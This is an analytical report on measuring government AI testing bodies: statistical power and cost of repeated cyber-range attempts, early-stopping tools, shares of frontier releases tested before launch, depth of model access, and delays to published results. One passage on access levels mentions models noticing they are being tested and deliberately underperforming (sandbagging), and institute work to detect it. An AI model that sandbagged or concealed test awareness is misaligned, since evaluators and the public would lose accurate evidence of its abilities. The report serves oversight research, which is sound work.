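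A low score at a low cap is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a cyber ability, but may be good evidence about its ability to give medical advice. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, says more generally that a raw score is fine where it barely changes with spending, but that other scores need a metric that accounts for spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against tokens, as does Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

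The cap is also easy to game. A body could raise it a hundredfold on a medical benchmark and report the increase in test-time computing without learning anything new. It is more useful to know whether scores were still rising when the test stopped, and the UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis.

Methods that use less compute may recover part of what low token caps miss. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens, or up to 26.75 billion tokens. Even if the 20 runs are per task, the smaller test uses at most 2.14 billion, about a twelfth as many. But new models also solve new tasks, which Jorgensen and colleagues found hard to predict,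 so a short test may show that a model is better without showing what new things it can do.

### Three successes out of ten, or six

Repeating tests is the other main use of test-time computing, and two results from 2026 show why it matters. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, with a cap of 100 million tokens. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which solved it in 6 of 10.

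The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the result, runs from about 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the newer one. The intervals overlap widely, but that doesn't prove the rates are the same, so it's better to test the difference directly. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

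The scores of 3 and 6 alone would not have been enough to show that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but the institute had other evidence. The checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that range before.

Small samples are especially risky when a model fails every time. Most of the institute's cyber tasks get five attempts. A model that would succeed 45% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all five, so five failures can't rule out substantial ability.

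The number of attempts needed to separate two models depends on how far apart they really are. A common approximation is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of attempts for each model, and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The constant 7.84 corresponds to the usual standards of a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.09 = 39.2, so each model needs 40 attempts. With ten attempts each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 29%.

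### What the extra attempts cost

AISI put the average cost of an attempt in the March study at around $10, with a maximum below $60, at a cap of 50 million tokens. The Last Ones allows twice as many tokens, so $20 is a reasonable low estimate. A high one is $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. Neither is a price for Mythos Preview, but together they give a range:

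| True success rates | Attempts per checkpoint | Attempts in all | Cost at $20 each | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 | 80 | $1,600 | $13,440 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 | 190 | $3,800 | $31,920 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 770 | $15,400 | $129,360 |

These sums are small next to even a modest budget. Computing makes up about 6.8% of the total in the Institute for Progress cost model, which would come to about $1.02 million a year of the US centre's former $15 million budget. Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 60% would take between 0.2% and 1.3% of that amount, and distinguishing 40% from 50% would take between 1.5% and 13%.

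The US centre could therefore have afforded 40 attempts per model on one important range, but a whole suite would cost far more. Making 40 attempts at each of 107 tasks takes 4,280 attempts per model, which would cost about $43,000 at the March average and up to $257,000 at the maximum, a quarter of the year's computing budget. Five attempts per task would cost about $5,400 per model at the average price, which helps to explain why testers usually settle for five.

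Time can be a tighter limit than money. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours to get through Zero Energy. At that pace, 80 attempts would take almost 17 days if run one after another, but under two days if spread across ten copies of the network. A body with little time before a release may therefore get more from extra servers than from a larger token allowance.

The hardest tests will probably become more expensive. In February, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which would make them almost six times as long after a year. Based on the institute's relationship between task length and tokens, the longest tests would then need roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens. Unless prices fall, a fixed computing budget would buy proportionately fewer attempts.

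However, spending more on computing extends what a test can measure only when models are completing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if humans did them, or they may be using more computing for the same task.

Some uses of a test don't need a precise success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a model may already have an ability but show it inconsistently, so the barrier for some attackers is the cost of trying often enough. Irregular measures this as cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $20 an attempt, a success on The Last Ones would cost about $67 with the older checkpoint and $33 with the newer one. Both amounts are trivial to a criminal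 attacking many weak targets, so the gap between the checkpoints hardly matters for that threat. The gap matters more against a defended network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts.

### When to stop repeating a test

A testing body can save computing power by stopping tests whose results are clear after a few attempts and repeating only the doubtful ones. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes the way Inspect, the institute's testing software, already allowed this. In 2026 the institute added optstop, a free tool for deciding statistically when to stop.

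After each batch of results, the optstop tool calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that testing stops when this interval is narrow enough or has stopped getting narrower. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success can be the most important result in a safety test.

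Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks repeated ten times. He ran every test in full, recorded where the tool would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the full score. The tool would have avoided 57% to 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by 0.006 on average and never by more than 0.022.

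The largest saving came from stopping after 54 of 2,000 runs, so the tool could not have tried more than 54 of the 200 tasks. That was enough to estimate the average score, but a safety tester may need to know about the remaining tasks, at least 146 of them, because one could be the dangerous one. In a separate simulation of pass/fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The safeguard for rare successes had no effect in the main experiment because no model scored below 1%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

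The tool would save much less on a test like The Last Ones. Its default target is a 97% interval no more than five percentage points wide. For a single pass/fail task with a success rate near 50%, that would take about 1,900 attempts, costing almost $320,000 at $168 each. An interval 30 points wide would still take about 52 attempts. Ten attempts are far too few for either interval, so the tool would have little to cut.

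## Access to models and the number tested before release

A testing body can have money, staff and computing power and still have no model to test. Governments like to publish how many tests their experts have done because a high number suggests that developers cooperate. By December 2025 the UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its then director, Beaumont (2025). By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On these figures, the US centre seems to have done a third more work with about a third of the staff.

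### Why the two counts can't be compared

The British figure is a count of models, while the American figure is a count of evaluations. One model can go through several evaluations, such as one for hacking and one for biology. If the US centre ran four on each model, 40 evaluations would cover 10 models. But one evaluation can cover several models, and NIST lists one that covered several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. At two models per evaluation, 40 evaluations would cover up to 80 models.

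Counting tested models is harder because developers often send testers an early version of a model and change it before release. The UK AISI, for example, tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and a reader of the total can't tell whether they count as one model or two.

Neither total is limited to pre-deployment tests. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the 30 models as mainly general-purpose language models, plus open-source ones "where relevant". NIST's figure of 40 counts "such evaluations", which could mean tests before release, assessments after release or other research, since the preceding sentence covers all three. NIST adds only that some of the models were still unreleased. The US centre also tests open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which it can do without anyone's permission.

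Both counts are also out of date. A British minister still gave the figure as "over 30" in April 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and so did the institute's parent department in its annual report that July (DSIT, 2026). The institute has tested at least seven more models since December 2025: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. "More than 30" means at least 31, so the total had reached at least 38 by December 2026.

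ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, which makes the American count harder to update. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July adds one evaluation, bringing the total to at least 42.

### The share of releases tested

A better measure is the share of frontier releases in a given period that a body tested before release:

share tested = T ÷ F

F is the number of frontier releases in the period, and T is the number of those that the body tested before release. The share T/F falls when developers stop cooperating or release models faster than the body can test them, whereas a running count of tested models can only rise.

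The result depends on which releases are counted and how. Someone other than the testing body should decide which releases count as frontier, for example by using an independent ranking, because the body could otherwise leave out models it missed. A model should count as released when outside customers can first use it, because developers now offer some models only to approved partners. Counting launches is simpler than counting models, since developers often release several related models on the same day.

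The British government doesn't publish the list of tested models needed for this calculation. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

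Outsiders therefore have to piece the list together from several places:

- The UK AI Security Institute published results in November 2025 from a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.
- The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave the institute Mythos Preview in April 2026.
- A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
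- ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee chair. He wrote that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.
- ITPro also relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from the institute. The two companies had launched three models on 22 September.

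Together with GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon, this gives ten launches between November 2025 and October 2026:

| Launch | Tested by the UK AISI before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Yes | MP's question, which the minister did not dispute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Institute's own publication |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Press report |
| Claude Fable | Yes | Minister's statement |
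| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Findings in OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | Director's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Director's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reportedly no | Press report |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Reportedly no | Press report |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Minister's speech |

It is unclear whether Gemini 4 Argon counts as tested before release. Narayan confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes this testing as happening before Google released the technology "more widely", which suggests that some customers already had it.

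The institute tested six of the ten launches (60%) before release if the press reports are right and Argon doesn't count, or nine (90%) if the reports are wrong and Argon does count. Neither company confirmed the reports to ITPro, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The institute tested all five launches before September 2026, but it may have tested only one of the five since. Readers could not have learned of this change from the official count of "more than 30".

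The tally has an important bias because it relies on public statements and press reports rather than a reading of every system card published that year. The institute publicises some of its tests and journalists publicise refusals, but the tally would miss a launch that nobody tested or asked about. The table includes no xAI or Meta models, although the MP asked about both companies. Another five launches of unknown status would widen the possible range to between 40% (6 of 15) and 93% (14 of 15).

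Some evidence suggests the true figure is towards the upper end for one developer. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model whose pre-release testing excluded the institute. Taken literally, this means the institute had tested every earlier one.

The same calculation is impossible for the US centre. A senior US official told Politico that American review before foreign access "has been our policy with every new frontier model", which would imply a share close to 100%. But the request to the companies came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and other agencies may do some of the reviews. The policy is therefore stronger evidence that the US government sees new models early than that the centre does.

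### What system cards credit to each body

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. Cards are useful evidence because they come from the developer rather than the testing body. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI found and none that the US centre found.

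A finding credited to the British institute in a card published at launch is strong evidence of testing before release, because the finding must predate the launch and a developer has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. The lack of any mention of the US centre is harder to interpret, because developers choose what goes into the card and are more likely to mention a tester who broke something than one who found nothing. The American agreements also allow testing in classified environments, whose results may never appear in a public document. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government had it taken offline, so it may have tested models whose cards don't credit it.

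Counts of vulnerabilities from different projects also can't be meaningfully added together. Beaumont reports that the institute's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens, while a project on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000. These totals depend on what counts as a vulnerability, how many people look for them and how weak the safeguards were to begin with, so they don't measure the teams' relative skill. If developers improve their safeguards, an equally skilled tester will find fewer vulnerabilities.

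### A ladder of access

The share treats every test alike, whether the body had a week with the ordinary product or a month with a version that never refuses. It therefore needs a second measure, the depth of access, which can be described as a ladder. Published evidence places the British and American bodies on it as follows:

| Level of access | What it adds | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
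| Public interface | What any customer can find out | Yes | Yes |
| Early interface | The same, before release | Yes, for example Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, for some unreleased models |
| Safeguards switched off | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Yes, for example in Zero Energy | Yes, "frequently" |
| Reasoning text visible | Whether the model noticed the test or held back | Partly, through research with Google DeepMind | Not stated by NIST |
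| Model weights | Private testing and further training | For open-weight models | For open-weight models |
| Information on training | Why the model behaves as it does | Yes, by its own account | Not stated by NIST |

Testers need to be able to switch off a model's safeguards because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is unable to do something or only trained to refuse. The AI Security Institute said in its first year that it needs two versions of a model. A "helpful only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing, shows what the model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. The version that the public will use shows how hard it would be to get past them. The institute also asked to be able to turn the filters around the model on and off, and to train the model further through the developer's interface, because further training can bring out abilities that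 prompts alone don't.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can show whether a model has recognised that it is being tested or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Beaumont says that the institute was trying out ways to detect sandbagging, and that its partnership with Google DeepMind covers monitoring reasoning text and gives the two organisations shared access to data. This does not show that the institute can read the reasoning in every pre-deployment test.

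A testing body that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, so the developer can't see the test questions. Without the weights, the institute asks the company to guarantee that it won't log the questions. The top level of access, information on training, is the hardest for outsiders to check. The UK AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches", but doesn't say which companies this covers or what they share.

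The levels don't always come in order. A body can download the weights of an open model while knowing nothing about how its developer trained it. A body's level also varies with the developer and the model. The UK AISI was below the lowest level for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic gave the model only to approved partners, all in the United States.

The EU AI Office can't be placed on the ladder in the same way because it starts with a legal right to access. The AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This right could place the Office high on the ladder, but the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

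### How many days of access

Neither the British nor the American body routinely publishes how long it has access to each model. The AI Security Institute's planned test lengths show only how much time it wants. The best evidence on timing concerns GPT-6 Astra. In early September a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested the model "only last week", so at least some of the testing took place shortly before release.

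A short testing window limits the kind of test a body can do. A light test takes only a few days to run, but the institute must also finish its checks and its report before launch if the developer is to act on the findings. The institute saves time by designing and reviewing its tests and drafting the report's form before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier model similar to the version the developer will release, but how similar the two must be remains an open question.

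US review can further shorten the UK AISI's testing window. If a developer finishes a model two weeks before launch and US agencies review it for ten days before the institute gets access, the institute has four days left. That may be enough to run light tests but not to check and report the results. The model would still count as tested before release, so a testing body should publish the dates its access began and ended alongside the release date.

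### How voluntary access developed

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release, though the agreement was not legally binding. The UK AI Security Institute had begun pre-deployment testing by 5 February 2024. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute their models before release. Both accounts can be true, because the institute could begin testing with access from only one developer.

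In August 2024 the US centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British and American bodies then carried out their first joint pre-deployment tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. By the end of 2025 the British government had memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. All three memoranda include commitments to work with the institute. DSIT now reports that the institute has access agreements with "the major frontier developers", but doesn't name them.

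On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and research, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website later that month. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

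British access was then interrupted. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AISI, and the White House request became public on 24 September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. Narayan attributed the resumption to weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. He was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

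### Does voluntary access compromise the tester?

Critics of voluntary access argue that a body which needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. It could soften a finding, delay it or choose a test less likely to embarrass the developer, and outsiders would struggle to notice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators in general as facing "a lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest. The Next Web reports that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth".

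A voluntary system can also mislead when the tester is honest. Developers decide which models to submit, so the results cover only those models. If a company held back its most worrying model, the published results would be too favorable.

Beaumont answers that developers keep coming back because the institute's tests are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". On this view, softening the findings would be self-defeating, since a developer gains nothing from a tester that misses flaws. Narayan also told Parliament that the institute's findings lead to changes in models before release. NIST likewise presents its agreements as a way to encourage voluntary improvements to products. Cooperation can also provide things that are hard to obtain by force, such as regular conversations with the engineers who know a model best.

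This explains well why developers welcome findings that they can fix, but it explains less about how they would respond to findings that would stop a launch. A vulnerability that a tester finds and the company repairs makes both look good, and even an alarming result such as Zero Energy is advertising for a model's capabilities. The institute would give better evidence of its independence if it published a serious finding over a developer's objections, or routinely named the developers that refused access. The second is unlikely because the government's policy is not to comment on access.

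In autumn 2026, the obstacle to access was partly a government. The Next Web said that withholding one model might be a one-off decision and that the next launch would show whether it was. Anthropic's next model, launched three weeks later, reportedly didn't reach the institute either. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested on X that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. His view isn't US policy, but it shows how access could become a bargaining chip in disputes unrelated to AI testing. The US centre doesn't face this problem, but the White House has asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, and critics told the Associated Press that this could lead to altered or muted findings.

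A law could compel developers to share their models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in British AI policy. But the committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more to support other testers, for example by developing its testing software and helping to set requirements for private testing firms. If it did so, it could test a smaller share of releases without having become less skilled.

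## Time from founding to first published evaluation

A testing body that has access to a model still has to produce results. The time from founding to first published evaluation shows how long a new body took to do this once. In that time it had to hire people, win access to a model, build or borrow tests, run them and get permission to publish. The calculation is a subtraction:

D = P − F

F is the founding date and P is the date of the first published evaluation. Both are open to argument.

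### Choosing the dates

The UK AISI launched on 2 November 2023 and published its first technical results 200 days later, on 20 May 2024. But the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, and counting from that announcement gives about 390 days. The count could also start when the taskforce began work. AISI lists a progress report of 7 September 2023 on the taskforce's "first 11 weeks", which puts that date in late June.

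The end date is just as uncertain. The results of May 2024 covered models that were already on the market, and the institute did not name them. Its first report on a named model that it had tested before release came on 19 November 2024, when the British and American bodies published their joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The possible answers for this one institute therefore run from 200 days to about 575:

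| Start | Days to first technical results (20 May 2024) | Days to first named pre-deployment report (19 November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce announced, April 2023 | about 390 | about 575 |
| Taskforce at work, late June 2023 | about 330 | about 515 |
| Institute launched, 2 November 2023 | 200 | 383 |

The US centre took about 380 days from its announcement at the start of November 2023 to its joint report with the British body, nearly twice the British body's 200 days. If the joint report ends the count for both, they tie. If the count starts when each body got its first leader, the US centre was faster. The Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly as its director in February 2024, about 285 days before the joint report, while the British taskforce published its first results about 330 days after Ian Hogarth became its chair.

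The arrival of the first leader is probably the fairest start, because a minister can announce a body long before anyone works there. The steps in between are also more informative than the total:

| Milestone | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| First leader | June 2023, before the launch | February 2024, about day 100 |
| First senior researchers | By September 2023, before the launch | April 2024, about day 170 |
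| First pre-deployment test | By 5 February 2024, day 95 | By October 2024, about day 355 |
| First published tool or guide | Inspect (testing software), 21 April 2024, day 171 | Draft guidance for developers, July 2024, about day 270 |
| First published test results | 20 May 2024, day 200 | 19 November 2024, about day 380 |

The two bodies were delayed at different stages. The British institute was testing unreleased models by day 95 at the latest, so more than half of the 200 days it took to publish its first results came after that testing began. The US centre signed its first access agreements about 300 days after it was announced, and published less than three months later. More engineers might have helped the British institute publish sooner, but would have done little to speed up the US centre.

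### Bodies in other countries

Most of the other bodies first appeared in published test results through an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members run joint exercises. Singapore's body took part in a first exercise with the British and American ones in November 2024. A later exercise, which AISI published on 17 July 2025, examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The Japanese, Korean, Canadian, Australian and European members all took part. Any of them may have published something earlier, so the times below are upper limits for every body except the British and American ones:

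| Body | Founding | First published test results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | May 2024 | 6½ months |
| US centre | November 2023 | November 2024 | 12½ months |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Joint exercise, by July 2025 | up to 18 months |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Joint exercise, by July 2025 | up to 17 months |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Joint exercise, by November 2024 | up to 6 months |
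| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Joint exercise, by July 2025 | up to 8 months |
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Joint exercise, by July 2025 | up to 8 months |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Joint exercise, by July 2025 | minus 4 months |

The Australian result is not meaningful because the government joined the exercise before it announced an institute. Singapore's six months is only slightly more meaningful. The government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that had existed since 2022, so the new institute started with staff and offices.

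Joint exercises are also weak evidence of what a body can do alone. AISI describes the aim of the July 2025 exercise as improving methods, which is different from judging a particular model. A member might have contributed only one set of tasks or checked answers in one language. Counting only a body's own evaluation of a named model would remove some of these dates.

### Bodies that have published nothing

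Leaving out bodies that have not yet published an evaluation makes the average time to first publication look shorter than it is, because the slowest bodies are the most likely to be left out.

Suppose that by 1 December 2026 neither the EU AI Office nor the Australian institute had published an evaluation of its own. The British and American bodies took an average of (200 + 380) ÷ 2 = 290 days to publish their first. By that date the EU AI Office had existed for about 1,040 days and the Australian institute for about 370. If both had published that day, the average for all four would be (200 + 380 + 1,040 + 370) ÷ 4, or about 500 days. Since neither had, the true average must be higher.

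Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They treat these patients as unfinished cases, known as censored observations, and count each one for as long as they observed it. The usual technique, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works like this for the four bodies:

1. At day 200 all four bodies are under observation and one publishes, so 3/4 of them remain unpublished.
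2. At day 370 the Australian institute leaves the calculation because it is no older than that. It counts neither as a success nor as a failure.
3. At day 380 two bodies remain, and one of them publishes. The unpublished share falls to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

The share of bodies that have not yet published an evaluation falls below one half at day 380, so the median time to publication is 380 days rather than about 290. Four bodies are far too few for a precise estimate, but the lower figure would still be an underestimate with forty.

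The waiting time for a body that has not yet published an evaluation depends on the chosen start date. On 1 December 2026, the EU AI Office had waited about 1,040 days since its founding, but only about 120 since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to evaluate models took effect. Some bodies may never intend to publish evaluations because their governments set them up to write guidelines. It makes sense to exclude these, but only on the basis of their founding documents, since otherwise any slow body could avoid being counted by announcing that testing was never its job. If a body has a duty to test and has published nothing, a table of first publications should show the time elapsed, such as "none after 1,040 days", because readers tend to skip a blank cell.

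### Why the first date goes stale

Time to first publication is fixed once a body publishes, so it doesn't reflect anything that happens later. The UK AISI's time would still be 200 days if all its testers resigned.

AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, and it says the best models of that period could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Publishing results on those models is weak evidence that a body can build something like Zero Energy. The US centre has changed even more since its joint report with AISI.

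Later bodies also had an easier start. Inspect has been free to use since April 2024, so an institute founded that November could begin with working software and published methods. If it published quickly, that was partly due to the British engineers who wrote them. The indicator is most useful in a body's first two years, when a long delay in publishing can be a sign of problems with hiring or access.

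### Days from a model's release to the published result

For older bodies, a better measure of speed is the release-to-result delay, the number of days between a model's release and the body's first published result on it. Unlike time from founding, it can be measured again for each model the body tests.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the British result followed on 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). CAISI (2026), as the US centre was then called, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint result on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) gives the release date of GPT-6.2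 Astra. AFP reported the start of GPT-6 Astra's rollout on 3 September.

| Model | Tester | Release (2026) | First published result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | 7 April | 13 April | 6 days |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre | 16 June | 17 July | 31 days |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 16 June | about 16–21 July | 30–35 days |
| Kimi K3 | Both | 16 July | 23 July | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | 3 September | 28 September | 25 days |
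| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | 17 November | 1 December | 14 days |

The British date for GLM-5.2 is an inference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its post without a date, between posts of 7 and 21 July. The post mentions a plan to test Kimi K3 too, so it probably appeared after that model's release on 16 July. The table omits GPT-5.5 for a similar reason. AISI lists that undated result between posts of 28 April and 5 May, and this margin of about a week is longer than the whole delay for Mythos Preview. A body that wants outsiders to judge its speed should date everything it publishes.

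Release dates also depend on the source and on what counts as a release. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) puts the release of GLM-5.2 on 13 June, three days before the American date. Kimi K3 was available as a hosted service on 16 July, but its developer planned to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the joint result.

The US centre completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. Extra testers would not have shortened those nine days. The British institute, with about three times the staff, took roughly as long to publish its result on the same model. Its July post also gave its result for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least two months after that model's release. The US centre had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. These delays probably depend more on which models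 a body prioritises than on how many staff it has.

### Keeping up with new releases

Whether a delay is long depends on how often new models arrive. The ten launches counted earlier, from November 2025 to October 2026, came about 35 days apart on average. The UK AISI's average delay for the five models in the table is about 17 days. A rule from the study of queues, Little's law, turns these two figures into a backlog:

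models awaiting a result = average delay ÷ average interval between releases

If results take an average of 17 days to publish and models launch an average of 35 days apart, about 0.5 models would be awaiting a published result at any time, which is a small backlog. But four of the launches came in the first 22 days of September 2026, or one every five or six days. If that pace continued and the institute tested every model with the same average delay, the backlog would be about three models.

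A slow result may also describe a model that its developer has already improved on. The institute's first result on GPT-6 Astra, about unsanctioned attacks in simulations, came after 25 days. Its Zero Energy result on the same model came after 89 days, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

Leaving out unfinished cases also distorts this average. By 26 October the institute's list had no post devoted to Claude Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, released 55 and 34 days earlier. The institute reportedly did not have access to either model before release, and without access there is no delay to measure. Counting them at 55 and 34 days raises the average from 17 days to at least 25. For the US centre, which has stopped publishing its research, every frontier model since Kimi K3 is an unfinished case.

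Caution can also cause delays. The UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in August, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. GPT-6 Astra launched during the pause. An institute that had kept testing might have scored better on speed, which is a good reason to record pauses alongside delays.

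### Speed, depth and secrecy

Measuring speed can reward shallow tests. The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, took seven days. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the developer hosted the model, and the overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. UK AISI and CAISI label the results preliminary. The assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, took 31 days and runs to 21 pages. It covers general ability, hacking, refusals of dangerous biology questions, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and to attackers who try to take over an AI agent. The difference in time doesn't mean the Kimi K3 testers were four times as productive. A body that had to keep its average delay down would always produce the shorter kind of assessment.

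Speed is still valuable, especially for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall released weights and users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The Kimi K3 result appeared before the weights were released. Defenders could learn from it that the model was well behind the best American ones, although it had completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. The more thorough findings on GLM-5.2 appeared a month after that model's release.

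Testing bodies can avoid much of this conflict by publishing in stages. The testers of Kimi K3 updated their page on 12 August, 27 days after the release. A body that reports the delays to both its first result and its full assessment has less reason to rush the full assessment.

A short delay doesn't prove that a test was shallow either, because much of the work can happen before the model's release. The 14 days for GPT-6.2 Astra exclude the five months of earlier work on Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, three times the five hours in the headlines, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs at the slower median would take 21 days back to back. The institute could publish within 14 days of the newer model's release because it had built the test in advance, had early access to the models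 and could run attempts in parallel. A short delay is therefore good evidence of capacity if the test is hard, but shows very little if the test is a public benchmark.

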